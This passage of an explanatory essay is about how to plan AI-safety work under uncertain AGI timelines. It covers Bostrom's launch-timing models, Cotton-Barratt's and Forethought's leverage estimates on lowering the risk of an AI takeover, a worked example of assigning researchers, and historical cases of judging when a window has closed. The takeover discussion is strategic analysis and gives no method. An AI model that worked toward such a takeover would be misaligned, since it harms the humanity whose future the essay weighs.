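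Bostrom then adds other considerations and concludes that they do not overturn this pattern. The figures barely change where safety research is fast, but they can change enormously where it is slow. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding a third assumption, that people value extra years less the more they already have, makes the best delay 4.4 years.

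### A short pause before launch

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year, so almost half of it is gone after about 16 months. It then falls much more slowly.

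In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months when the risk starts at 20% and 1.3 years when it starts at 50%. If the decision-maker can also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan is often to get there sooner and then pause.

This advice depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption of a burst of safety progress. Researchers will plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but if they learn no faster, there is much less reason to hurry to build one.

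In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is, and a series of tests gives imperfect evidence. The best policy is a rule for responding to the test results instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because good results allow earlier launches. As with the soil survey, the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

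### Objections to Bostrom's model

The main objection is moral. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that people alive today also care about their children's future and about whether the world ends, and that a count of healthy years leaves much of this out. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. A third defended Bostrom, arguing that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

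Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible position. That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it also means that nobody should treat his delays as recommendations for humanity as a whole.

The result depends heavily on the moral view. If the aim is a long future for humanity, the main drawback of waiting becomes the chance that another catastrophe ends civilisation first, rather than the deaths of individuals. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it. For a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula then gives a delay of about 29 years instead of eight months. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), models what would be rational for humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few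 percent could be worth taking, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

Averages can also hide who is harmed. In the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life is slightly better than no launch, because it raises the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, and he also considers giving priority to the worst off. He thinks such priority favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

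In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that nobody controls the date. A badly designed pause might push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterward could be more sudden and more dangerous. Häggström's reading is still understandable, because many of the model's best plans involve reaching AGI sooner.

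Hurrying is especially risky if the pause never happens. In Bostrom's scenario, AGI is ten years away, the risk is 50% today, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. His best plan is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 26%. Developers who hurried but did not pause would launch with a 50% risk, compared with about 30% if they took the full ten years and did not pause.

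Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that do best in his model. A longer pause would require rivals or governments to agree, so anyone following his advice would need good reason to expect that agreement before speeding up.

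## Dividing effort between early and late deadlines

Suppose a city believes that a flood has a 20% chance of coming in year three and will otherwise come in year twelve. It can spend its last £1 million on sirens or new pumps. Buying sirens now would save 400 lives in the early flood but make no difference in the late one, because the city would otherwise buy them before then. The pumps take five years to install, so they would help only in the late flood, where they would save 80 lives. On average, the sirens save 80 lives (20% of 400) and the pumps save 64 (80% of 80). The city should therefore buy the sirens, even though the late flood is four times as likely.

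The rule is to weigh each scenario by its probability multiplied by its *leverage*, the expected effect of a unit of effort given that the scenario comes true:

value of effort = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario

If a plan helps in several scenarios, its total value is the sum of its value in each one. The sirens are the better choice if they would save more than 320 lives, which is four times as many as the pumps would save.

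Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people who work on AI risk have paid far more attention to the probabilities of early and late scenarios than to the leverage they have in each. Leverage may be higher in early scenarios because, as with early risks in general, only people working now can prepare for them.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to measure this effect for AI safety. He compared work on making AI safe if it reached roughly human level within 20 years (by 2035) with work on making it safe if that took 20 to 70 years.

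Nobody knew how hard either problem was. Suppose a problem might need anything from one researcher-year to a million, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. There are six such steps, so raising the total effort from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 adds a sixth to the chance of success, and so does raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of success is then a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of total effort, x:

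chance of success = a + b × ln(x)

extra chance from one more unit of effort = b/x

One more researcher-year adds about 0.07 percentage points when the total is 100 researcher-years, and about 0.007 when it is 1,000. Leverage is therefore inversely proportional to the total effort a problem will receive before somebody needs the solution, including future work.

The constant b depends only weakly on how uncertain people are about a problem's difficulty. If they thought one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, b would differ by a factor of two between the two problems. Cotton-Barratt left this dependence out of his simple models.

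His direct-work model multiplies three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S is the early problem and L is the late one. For each problem, p is the probability of facing it, r is the total effort it will receive, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave him eight estimates of the probability ratio and five of each of the other ratios.

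| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort, late ÷ early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Effort so far, late ÷ early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With the median estimates, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem is about three times as valuable as one on the late problem. The large difference in total effort outweighs the low probability. But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. The lowest estimates give 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, and the highest give 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153.

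Averaging the possible amounts of total effort can also understate the leverage of extra work. If the early problem is equally likely to receive 10 researcher-years or 1,000, the average is 505, and one more year seems to matter very little. But leverage depends on 1/x, where x is total effort, and the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000 is about 1/20. The chance that hardly anybody will work on a problem therefore greatly raises the leverage of working on it, so Cotton-Barratt advised averaging the reciprocals.

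The direct-work model assumes that work done today does not change how much other people do later. He doubted this, because research attracts more researchers, so he also built a growth model that goes to the opposite extreme. In this model the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and somebody who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. An extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the only thing that matters is how much one unit adds to the work done so far, h. If people have done 50 researcher-years on the early problem and 150 on the late one, one more year raises the early total by 2% and the late total by 0.67%. The comparison becomes:

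value of early work ÷ value of late work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On these figures, work on the late problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. The extreme estimates put this ratio anywhere from 0.17 to 17. The growth model also favours late work by assuming that attention grows without levelling off until the solution is needed, which could be 70 years away.

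Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that early and late work were of broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in one was often better than a typical opportunity in the other. The medians support this, although a factor of 153 would not. He also concluded that work on the late problem was useful mainly because it attracted more people, and that those doing it should plan it accordingly. His case for moving effort towards early scenarios was weaker, and he warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

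His inputs are now out of date. When he collected them, almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive after 2035 than before. Ord's current figures imply a roughly 40% chance that it arrives before 2035 and about the same chance that it arrives between 2035 and 2085, assuming a constant hazard rate between the dates he gives. If the probability ratio is 1 and the other medians stay the same, the direct-work model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour early work. But the other medians are just as old, and since he collected them the field has grown and only nine of the original 20 years remain.

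The method still works if planners choose a new boundary and make new estimates. If "early" means within five years, Ord's 1 in 5 chance gives a probability ratio of 0.25, close to the 2015 figure of 0.22. Planners then face much the same choice as Cotton-Barratt's colleagues did, but have much less time.

### What a success is worth

In Cotton-Barratt's models, preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever the catastrophe would happen. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Even if AI does not take over, the future might go badly, and how well it goes may depend on when advanced AI arrives.

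They therefore separate work that lowers the risk of an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if there is no takeover:

gain from lowering the risk = extra chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover

gain from improving the future = extra value of the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, and the future without one is worth 25 on a scale where takeover is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100. Raising the chance to 81% adds 0.25 points of expected value. Raising the value from 25 to 26 while keeping the chance at 80% adds 0.8 points. Each kind of work is worth more when the other problem is closer to being solved.

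MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate the value of a future without AI takeover by asking how likely humanity is to get past four other problems. The first is extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. The second is a catastrophe such as a war or an engineered pandemic. The third is that the people in power might have values that would never lead to a very good future, even after careful reflection. The fourth is that people might settle on their values too hastily, or groups with different values might fail to reach good compromises.

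Each percentage in the table is the chance of avoiding a problem, given that humanity has avoided takeover and the problems in the rows above.

| Problem avoided | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
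| Bad values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the four chances. Taylor's for 2027, for example, is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

The middle date does best in Taylor's reasoning about power because the risks from the United States and China are both moderate then. If AI automates research by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of getting so far ahead that nobody else can resist it, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does, for a risk of about 19%. She gives China a 10% chance of the same lead, with an even chance that extreme concentration of power follows, which adds 5 percentage points. By 2045, the American part of the risk has fallen to about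 2% because both American dominance and a coup have become less likely. But China's chance of a decisive lead has risen to 50%, and its part of the risk to 25%.

On Taylor's figures, the future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if AI automates research in 2035 as in 2027. MacAskill's figures give 1.54. Somebody who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to lower it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier date to have more leverage. The corresponding ratios for 2035 against 2045 are 1.93 and 1.58. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, so her ratio should be about 1.75. The order of the dates stays the same.)

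These ratios measure only leverage, so a planner still has to multiply by the probabilities. If the planner thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, then on Taylor's figures a 0.65-point reduction in 2027 is as good as a one-point reduction in 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once should probably focus on early dates when working to prevent takeover. They may be able to reduce the risk much more in those cases, because fewer people will have had time to help. Funders should probably aim for dates closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2027. If progress started later, it would also probably be slower, giving funders more time to pay for AI workers, whose numbers they could increase much faster than those of human researchers.

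Later dates would also give people who care about these risks more time to gather resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be roughly two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors would also have longer to respond. If returns are logarithmic, a small group's effect depends on its share of all the effort, so a group that grows sixfold while the whole field grows tenfold has less effect than before.

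For work that improves the future without takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend aiming for dates around 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. But an early date might be less dangerous than it seems if learning from human writing makes today's AI models unusually safe. People who work on AI safety also have close contacts at the leading AI companies, and they could later lose this influence if governments took over the projects or the lead moved to China.

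The authors call several of their numbers "illegible guesses". They at first expected later dates to give a better future, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first, so the figures are weak evidence for 2035. The argument that leverage depends on what happens after a success does not rely on these figures and applies to any plan for preventing a catastrophe.

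### Whether specialists already favour early dates

Planners also need to know what other people are already working on. Ord recommends hedging against early AI by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little hedging, but he suspects that specialists in AI risk may have gone further and bet on an early date. He admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

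If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, unemployment may have reached double digits, and the public may support regulation that seems impossible today. Ord therefore wants specialists to be more open to plans that would not work yet and less willing to give up their principles to please whoever is currently in charge. His example, in Wiblin's interview, is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start if AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if AI were ten years away.

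Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who doubted that broad timelines change much, replied to Ord that most people in the field should still focus on early dates. He argued that, besides being neglected, early scenarios are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that they are riskier, which he thinks gives most kinds of work more leverage. People also think more clearly about dangers that are close and concrete.

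Greenblatt added that work for early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work for late dates is less useful if AI comes early. This could matter more than the other reasons. A method for monitoring today's models may still help with their successors, while a student who is halfway through a doctorate when AI arrives has produced very little. Greenblatt bases this judgement on experience and offers no measurements. The objection he takes most seriously is that a large part of the field should be working to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doubts both claims but is very uncertain.

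One participant in the debate doubted that preparing for early AI does little harm if AI comes late. This critic argued that Anthropic and other developers use the possibility that AI is coming soon to justify being at the forefront, where they can try to make it safe, and that they then push the forefront forward. Someone else replied that companies founded to build AGI would do so whatever their justification. That may be true of the companies, but the justification can also persuade people to work for them or fund them.

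The objection is weak against research on monitoring existing models, but much stronger against building a leading model in order to study it, because that could make the early scenario more likely. A planner who treats the probabilities as fixed would count the project's benefits in the early scenario but miss the harm of making that scenario more likely.

Another commenter rejected Ord's view that specialists are already hedging well. This person argued that too many of them try to solve alignment and too few try to delay advanced AI, although there is less chance of solving alignment in time if AI comes soon. Research on problems other than alignment often assumes that there will be years to use the results, and the commenter had seen almost no reports on how to solve these problems without that time. So a community can talk constantly about early dates and still do work that would be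 useful only later. Testing Ord's suspicion would require sorting projects by when they take effect.

Fear of regret can lead people to put too little effort into either early or late deadlines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would seem to have wasted twenty years if it did not come. Ord now argues, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work obsolete. In both cases, a plan that turns out to be wasted may still have been right given what people knew when they chose it.

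### Differences between plans and people

Some plans suit particular dates so well that general arguments about leverage hardly matter. The examples below come from Delaney and from Forethought.

| Plan | Most useful if AI comes |
|---|---|
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Very early |
| Detailed plans that use only techniques available today | Early |
| US government policy | At almost any time |
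| Policy in China and in middle-sized powers | In the middle or late |
| Support for politicians in junior offices | In the middle or late |
| Outreach to school and university students | In the middle or late |

A reader of Delaney's article suggested going further with a table that has a column for each period and an estimate of leverage in every cell. A plan that does well in every column would be a strong choice for someone very uncertain about the date.

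Delaney also lists considerations that depend on a person's other beliefs. Somebody who thinks the overall risk is low may find that most of it lies in early scenarios. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early, and the chance of disaster is 30% if it does and 5% if it comes late. The early scenario then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the late one 4, so 60% of the risk comes from the early scenario. Somebody who thinks disaster is very likely in either case may prefer to focus on late scenarios, because they offer the best remaining chance of success. People who think the current US administration will not listen to them also have a reason to work towards a time when somebody else is in office.

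Delaney also argues that people can usually switch from early plans to late ones if the early date passes, but not the other way once time has run out. This is a good reason to lean towards early plans, except where the late plan, such as building a movement, has to start now.

Delaney finds the reasons for favouring early dates a bit stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That is around 2033 on Ord's distribution and early 2029 on the forecast Kokotajlo made in March 2026. Delaney acknowledges that a single date is a great simplification and that people with the same forecast should still specialise in different dates, with those at AI companies or in important government posts focusing on very early dates and school pupils on later ones.

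A career example shows how much the leverage estimate can matter. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) considers somebody who could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036, with no benefit after that. If the important decisions about AI will all happen by the end of 2033 and every year counts equally, the two options are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the rate.

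The post replaces the single date with an estimate, from a conversation with Greenblatt, of when the most important decisions will happen. It then multiplies each period's share by an assumed leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
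| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before weighting, the degree is worth taking, because the student misses the 15% of decisions before 2029 but gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%. After weighting, the student misses 44% and gains about 17%, so the job is much better.

The degree stops being worthwhile once the leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times the leverage in the following years (because 15 × 1.2 = 18). The post uses 3, which its author took from a 2024 survey about a slightly different question and admits may be completely wrong. The calculation also counts work only in the period when somebody does it, but a report written in 2028 could still affect a decision in 2031, which is a further reason to take the job.

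### A worked portfolio

Suppose a charity has 100 researchers to assign. It estimates a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years and an 80% chance that it will arrive later. Other organisations have 50 researchers on the early problem. By the time anyone needs a solution to the late problem, 450 other researchers will have worked on it. Each doubling of effort on a problem adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving it. Assume for now that success is worth the same in both scenarios and that work on one problem does not help with the other.

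Leverage on a problem falls as the charity adds researchers to it, so the charity should assign each new researcher to the problem with the higher product of probability and leverage until the two products are equal.

| Problem | Probability | Leverage of one more researcher (percentage points) | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before the charity helps | 20% | 0.29 | 0.058 |
| Late, before the charity helps | 80% | 0.032 | 0.026 |
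| Early, with 70 more researchers | 20% | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| Late, with 30 more researchers | 80% | 0.030 | 0.024 |

The best division is 70 researchers on the early problem and 30 on the late one. There is a quick way to find it. With logarithmic returns, the total effort on each problem, including everybody else's, should be proportional to its probability. There are 600 researchers altogether, so 120 should work on the early problem, and others already provide 50 of them:

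0.2 × 600 − 50 = 70

A charity should assign 70 researchers to the early problem because others have neglected it. If the charity looked only at the probabilities, it would assign 20. The next table uses different assumptions.

| Change | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 |
| The chance of early AI is 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Others have 100 researchers on the early problem | 30 | 70 |
| Others will provide only 250 for the late problem | 30 | 70 |
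| Success is worth 1.29 times as much if AI comes late | 47 | 53 |
| Success is worth 1.54 times as much if AI comes late | 34 | 66 |
| Each researcher on the late problem trains one more | 25 | 75 |
| A fifth of the work on the early problem also helps with the late one | 98 | 2 |
| Both of the last two changes | 32 | 68 |

Most of these changes reverse the division, though none is extreme. If Ord is right that specialists already favour early dates, others may have 100 researchers on the early problem instead of 50, and the charity should move most of its own to the late one. If Greenblatt is right that work for early dates transfers, even a little transfer means that almost everybody should work on the early problem. But if each researcher on the late problem can train one more, that outweighs the transfer. If only the probability of the early problem changes, more than half the researchers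 should work on it as long as that probability is above 1 in 6.

The charity loses little if its division is slightly wrong. The best division raises its overall chance of success by 3.3 percentage points. An equal division raises it by 3.2, and so does putting everybody on the early problem. Dividing researchers by probability alone raises it by 2.9, and putting everybody on the late problem raises it by 2.3.

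If the chance of early AI is really 10%, dividing the researchers equally gives 2.4 points, close to the best possible 2.6, but putting everybody on the early problem gives only 1.6. A charity that can't decide between 10% and 20% should use the average, 15%, and assign 40 researchers to the early problem and 60 to the late one.

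## Judging whether a window has closed

Suppose a beetle that kills pine trees has spread through forests on both sides of a border. The two countries can wipe it out only if both spray, because beetles from an untreated side would fly back across. Talks about joint spraying have just failed, and some officials think it is too late. To check whether it is, they have to ask what exactly has become impossible, what is preventing it, and what observations would settle the matter.

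### What has become impossible?

"Too late" can mean that nobody can reach the goal, that one plan cannot work, or that a particular person can no longer help. When one plan fails, others may remain, as in the flood example. If the neighbour won't spray, the country can still plant trees that resist the beetle. An entomologist whose minister ignores her may have lost her influence, but a farmers' union could still change the minister's mind, so she would do better to advise the union than to announce that it is too late to save the forests.

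A claim that a window has closed is easier to check when it names a goal, a group of people and a date, as in "No plan that either government could start this year would save half the northern forest."

### What is in the way, and can it change?

| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The beetle covers more forest than the aircraft can spray | More aircraft, if they arrive before the trees die |
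| Institutional | The law requires every landowner's consent | A new law, which takes about two years |
| Lack of will | The neighbour's minister refuses | A new minister, or a summer in which many trees die |

A minister may refuse for thirty years, and a government can sometimes solve a shortage of aircraft with money, though people tend to treat political obstacles as temporary and physical ones as permanent. The obstacle also has to disappear early enough. Suppose the beetle will be beyond control in six years and spraying takes two, so the neighbour has to agree within four. If the neighbour has a 10% chance of changing its mind each year, the chance that it does so in time is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If it had to agree within one year, the chance would be only 10%. The neighbour could change its mind in both cases, so knowing that it could isn't enough for the officials to decide whether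 to keep trying.

A lack of will can also create a physical obstacle. If the minister keeps refusing to act, the beetle will spread until even a willing minister could not stop it.

### How much a failure proves

Failed talks are weaker evidence than they seem, because talks often fail even when an agreement is possible. Suppose a round of talks has a 90% chance of failing if the window is closed and a 60% chance if it is open. The odds that it is closed then change as follows:

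new odds = old odds × (chance of failure if closed ÷ chance of failure if open) = old odds × 1.5

An official who starts with an even chance that the window is closed should raise it to only 60% after one failure.

| Failed rounds | Chance that the window is closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 8 | 96% |

These figures assume that the failures are independent. If the same minister refuses three times for the same reason, the second and third refusals add very little evidence, and the chance stays close to 60%.

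The officials would learn more from an agreement than from a failure. On the same assumptions, talks have a 40% chance of producing an agreement if the window is open and a 10% chance if it is closed, since governments sometimes sign agreements that later collapse. One agreement after three failures would lower the chance that the window is closed from 77% to 46%.

The officials can also look for an observation that is much more likely in one case than in the other. For example, they could ask the neighbour to let one team of foresters across the border. Suppose the neighbour would refuse this request 95% of the time if the window is closed, but only 20% of the time if it is open. A single refusal would then raise the chance that the window is closed from 50% to 83%, a larger increase than three failed rounds of talks would produce.

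### Sunk costs, shifting targets and despair

One reason people misread even good evidence is the money they have already spent. Suppose the government has spent £80 million on spraying and needs £20 million more to finish. Saving the forest is worth £150 million, and the chance of success is now 10%. Finishing would yield £15 million on average, less than the £20 million it would cost, so the government should stop. If the chance were 20%, finishing would yield £30 million on average, so the government should finish, even though its total spending would reach £100 million. The £80 million is gone in both cases and should not affect the choice.

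People also change the target. A campaign to eradicate the beetle may become one to contain it, and later one to slow its spread. Each change may be sensible, but if the campaign keeps its name and slogans, nobody records that eradication failed. Pessimists can instead raise the target. If the neighbour agrees to spray once, they can insist that only spraying twice would have counted.

Predicting that an effort will fail can make it fail. Suppose the spraying works if at least eight of ten districts take part, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of success is then 93%. If an expert announces that the effort is hopeless and each district's chance falls to 60%, the chance of success falls to 17%. When the effort then fails, the expert seems to have been right. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this complaint about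 AI, calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This is a reason to be careful about announcing that a window has closed, but not a reason to deny it when the obstacle is physical, since hope won't make the beetle retreat.

The best protection is to set the criteria before the evidence arrives. The officials could write in January that they will spend the remaining money on resistant trees if the neighbour has not started spraying by 1 May, when the beetles hatch. They should also say who will judge whether the condition has been met and what would make them resume the talks. Criteria chosen in advance can still be bad, but people who later want to ignore them have to give a reason.

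### International control of atomic energy, 1945–49

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government wanted to prevent an arms race. In March 1946 a committee set up by Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, published a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee, whose members included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe that inspectors could police such plants if rival governments ran them.

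In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan, which became known as the Baruch Plan, to a United Nations commission. He had added provisions that the authority should punish violators and that no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and would work out the controls separately. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The talks reached a formal deadlock in 1948.

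There are at least four candidates for the date when international control became impossible:

| Date | Event | Why the window may have closed |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Stalin orders an all-out effort to build a bomb | He would not have given it up |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | Each side demands that the other take the first risk |
| December 1946 | The commission votes without Soviet support | The American plan has no route to adoption |
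| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb | Two countries now have atomic weapons |

Historians disagree. Barton Bernstein (1974), in *The Quest for Security*, argues that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. That leaves open whether different leaders could have reached an agreement. David Holloway (1994), who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb*, doubts that any American approach would have persuaded Stalin to do without a bomb. If he is right, there may never have been a window while Stalin was in power. Gregg Herken (1980), in *The Winning Weapon*, puts more weight on the American belief that the monopoly would last, which made concessions seem unnecessary.

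Stalin's order of August 1945 is weaker evidence for Holloway's view than it looks, because a leader willing to accept international control would probably have given the same order in case the talks failed. A Soviet refusal of an offer that kept the veto and had the United States disarm early would have been much stronger evidence, but Washington never made that offer.

At first the obstacle was mainly a lack of will, but it became more physical each year. The United States had roughly nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 170 three years later. Inspectors can count factories, but the more bomb material a country has made, the more easily it can hide some. American planners also thought they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August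 1949.

The Baruch Plan itself had very little chance after December 1946. Keeping the bomb to one country was impossible by August 1949, but keeping it to a few was still possible. Most countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Anyone who concluded in 1949 that international control of any kind was hopeless would have been wrong.

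In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years that radical plans for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support, but that the support may be weak or cynical. This is a good reason not to treat a government's endorsement of a plan as proof that the window is open.

### The 1.5°C limit

The stricter of the Paris Agreement's two limits on warming is 1.5°C. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Scientists can therefore estimate a *remaining carbon budget*, the amount people can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying within a limit.

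The Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* put the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about four years of emissions at the current rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) gave a lower figure of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025, which leaves about 88 billion after that year's emissions. If emissions in 2026 match those of 2025, the two budgets will fall to about 128 and 46 billion tonnes by the start of 2027.

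If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, the total would be half of what it would be at today's rate over the same period. The time available is therefore:

years to reach zero = 2 × remaining budget ÷ yearly emissions

This gives about six years on the larger budget and two on the smaller. No country has replaced its power stations, vehicles and heating nearly that fast, and success would still bring only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The window for never exceeding 1.5°C is therefore closed for practical purposes. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* also projects that the world will pass 1.5°C within the next decade.

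Temperature records can confirm that the world has passed 1.5°C only about ten years after it happens, because the 1.5°C limit refers to a long-term average, usually over twenty years. A single hot year is not enough, so the limit was not necessarily passed in 2024, which was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century according to the World Meteorological Organization. Using the carbon budget allows a much earlier, though less certain, judgment.

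Many people now describe the goal as returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after a period above it, known as *overshoot*. This may be a good goal, but it is different from staying below 1.5°C, and a government that calls both goals "1.5°C" can miss the original one without admitting it. The UN Environment Programme estimates that lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or about five years of present emissions. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* that some damage would remain even if the temperature came back down. For example, seas would continue to rise.

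Some researchers think public deadlines were a mistake from the start. After a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), campaigners and politicians often claimed that the world had 12 years left to act. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues (2019) object that this presented a result about emissions scenarios as an abrupt threshold for disaster. If the date passes without obvious disaster, people may stop trusting the scientists. Others may decide that it is too late, or support desperate measures. Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

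Supporters of deadlines can reasonably reply that dates make governments act. Henk Dijkstra, who helped calculate the deadlines for climate action, hoped they would have this effect. After the 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers for a new target, and in June 2019 it wrote net zero emissions by 2050 into law. A carbon budget is also a real limit, so if somebody turns it into a misleading slogan, the remedy may be to reword the deadline rather than drop it.

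The warning about despair has not come true among governments so far. At their climate conference in November 2025, when the 1.5°C budget was almost gone, they kept the goal and resolved to limit the size and length of any overshoot. But the public may react differently, and governments have obvious reasons to keep a goal on paper. On the whole, the criticism by Asayama and colleagues is much stronger against "12 years to save the planet" than against a deadline stated with its goal, its probability and what people can still achieve afterwards, where it is weak.

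### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

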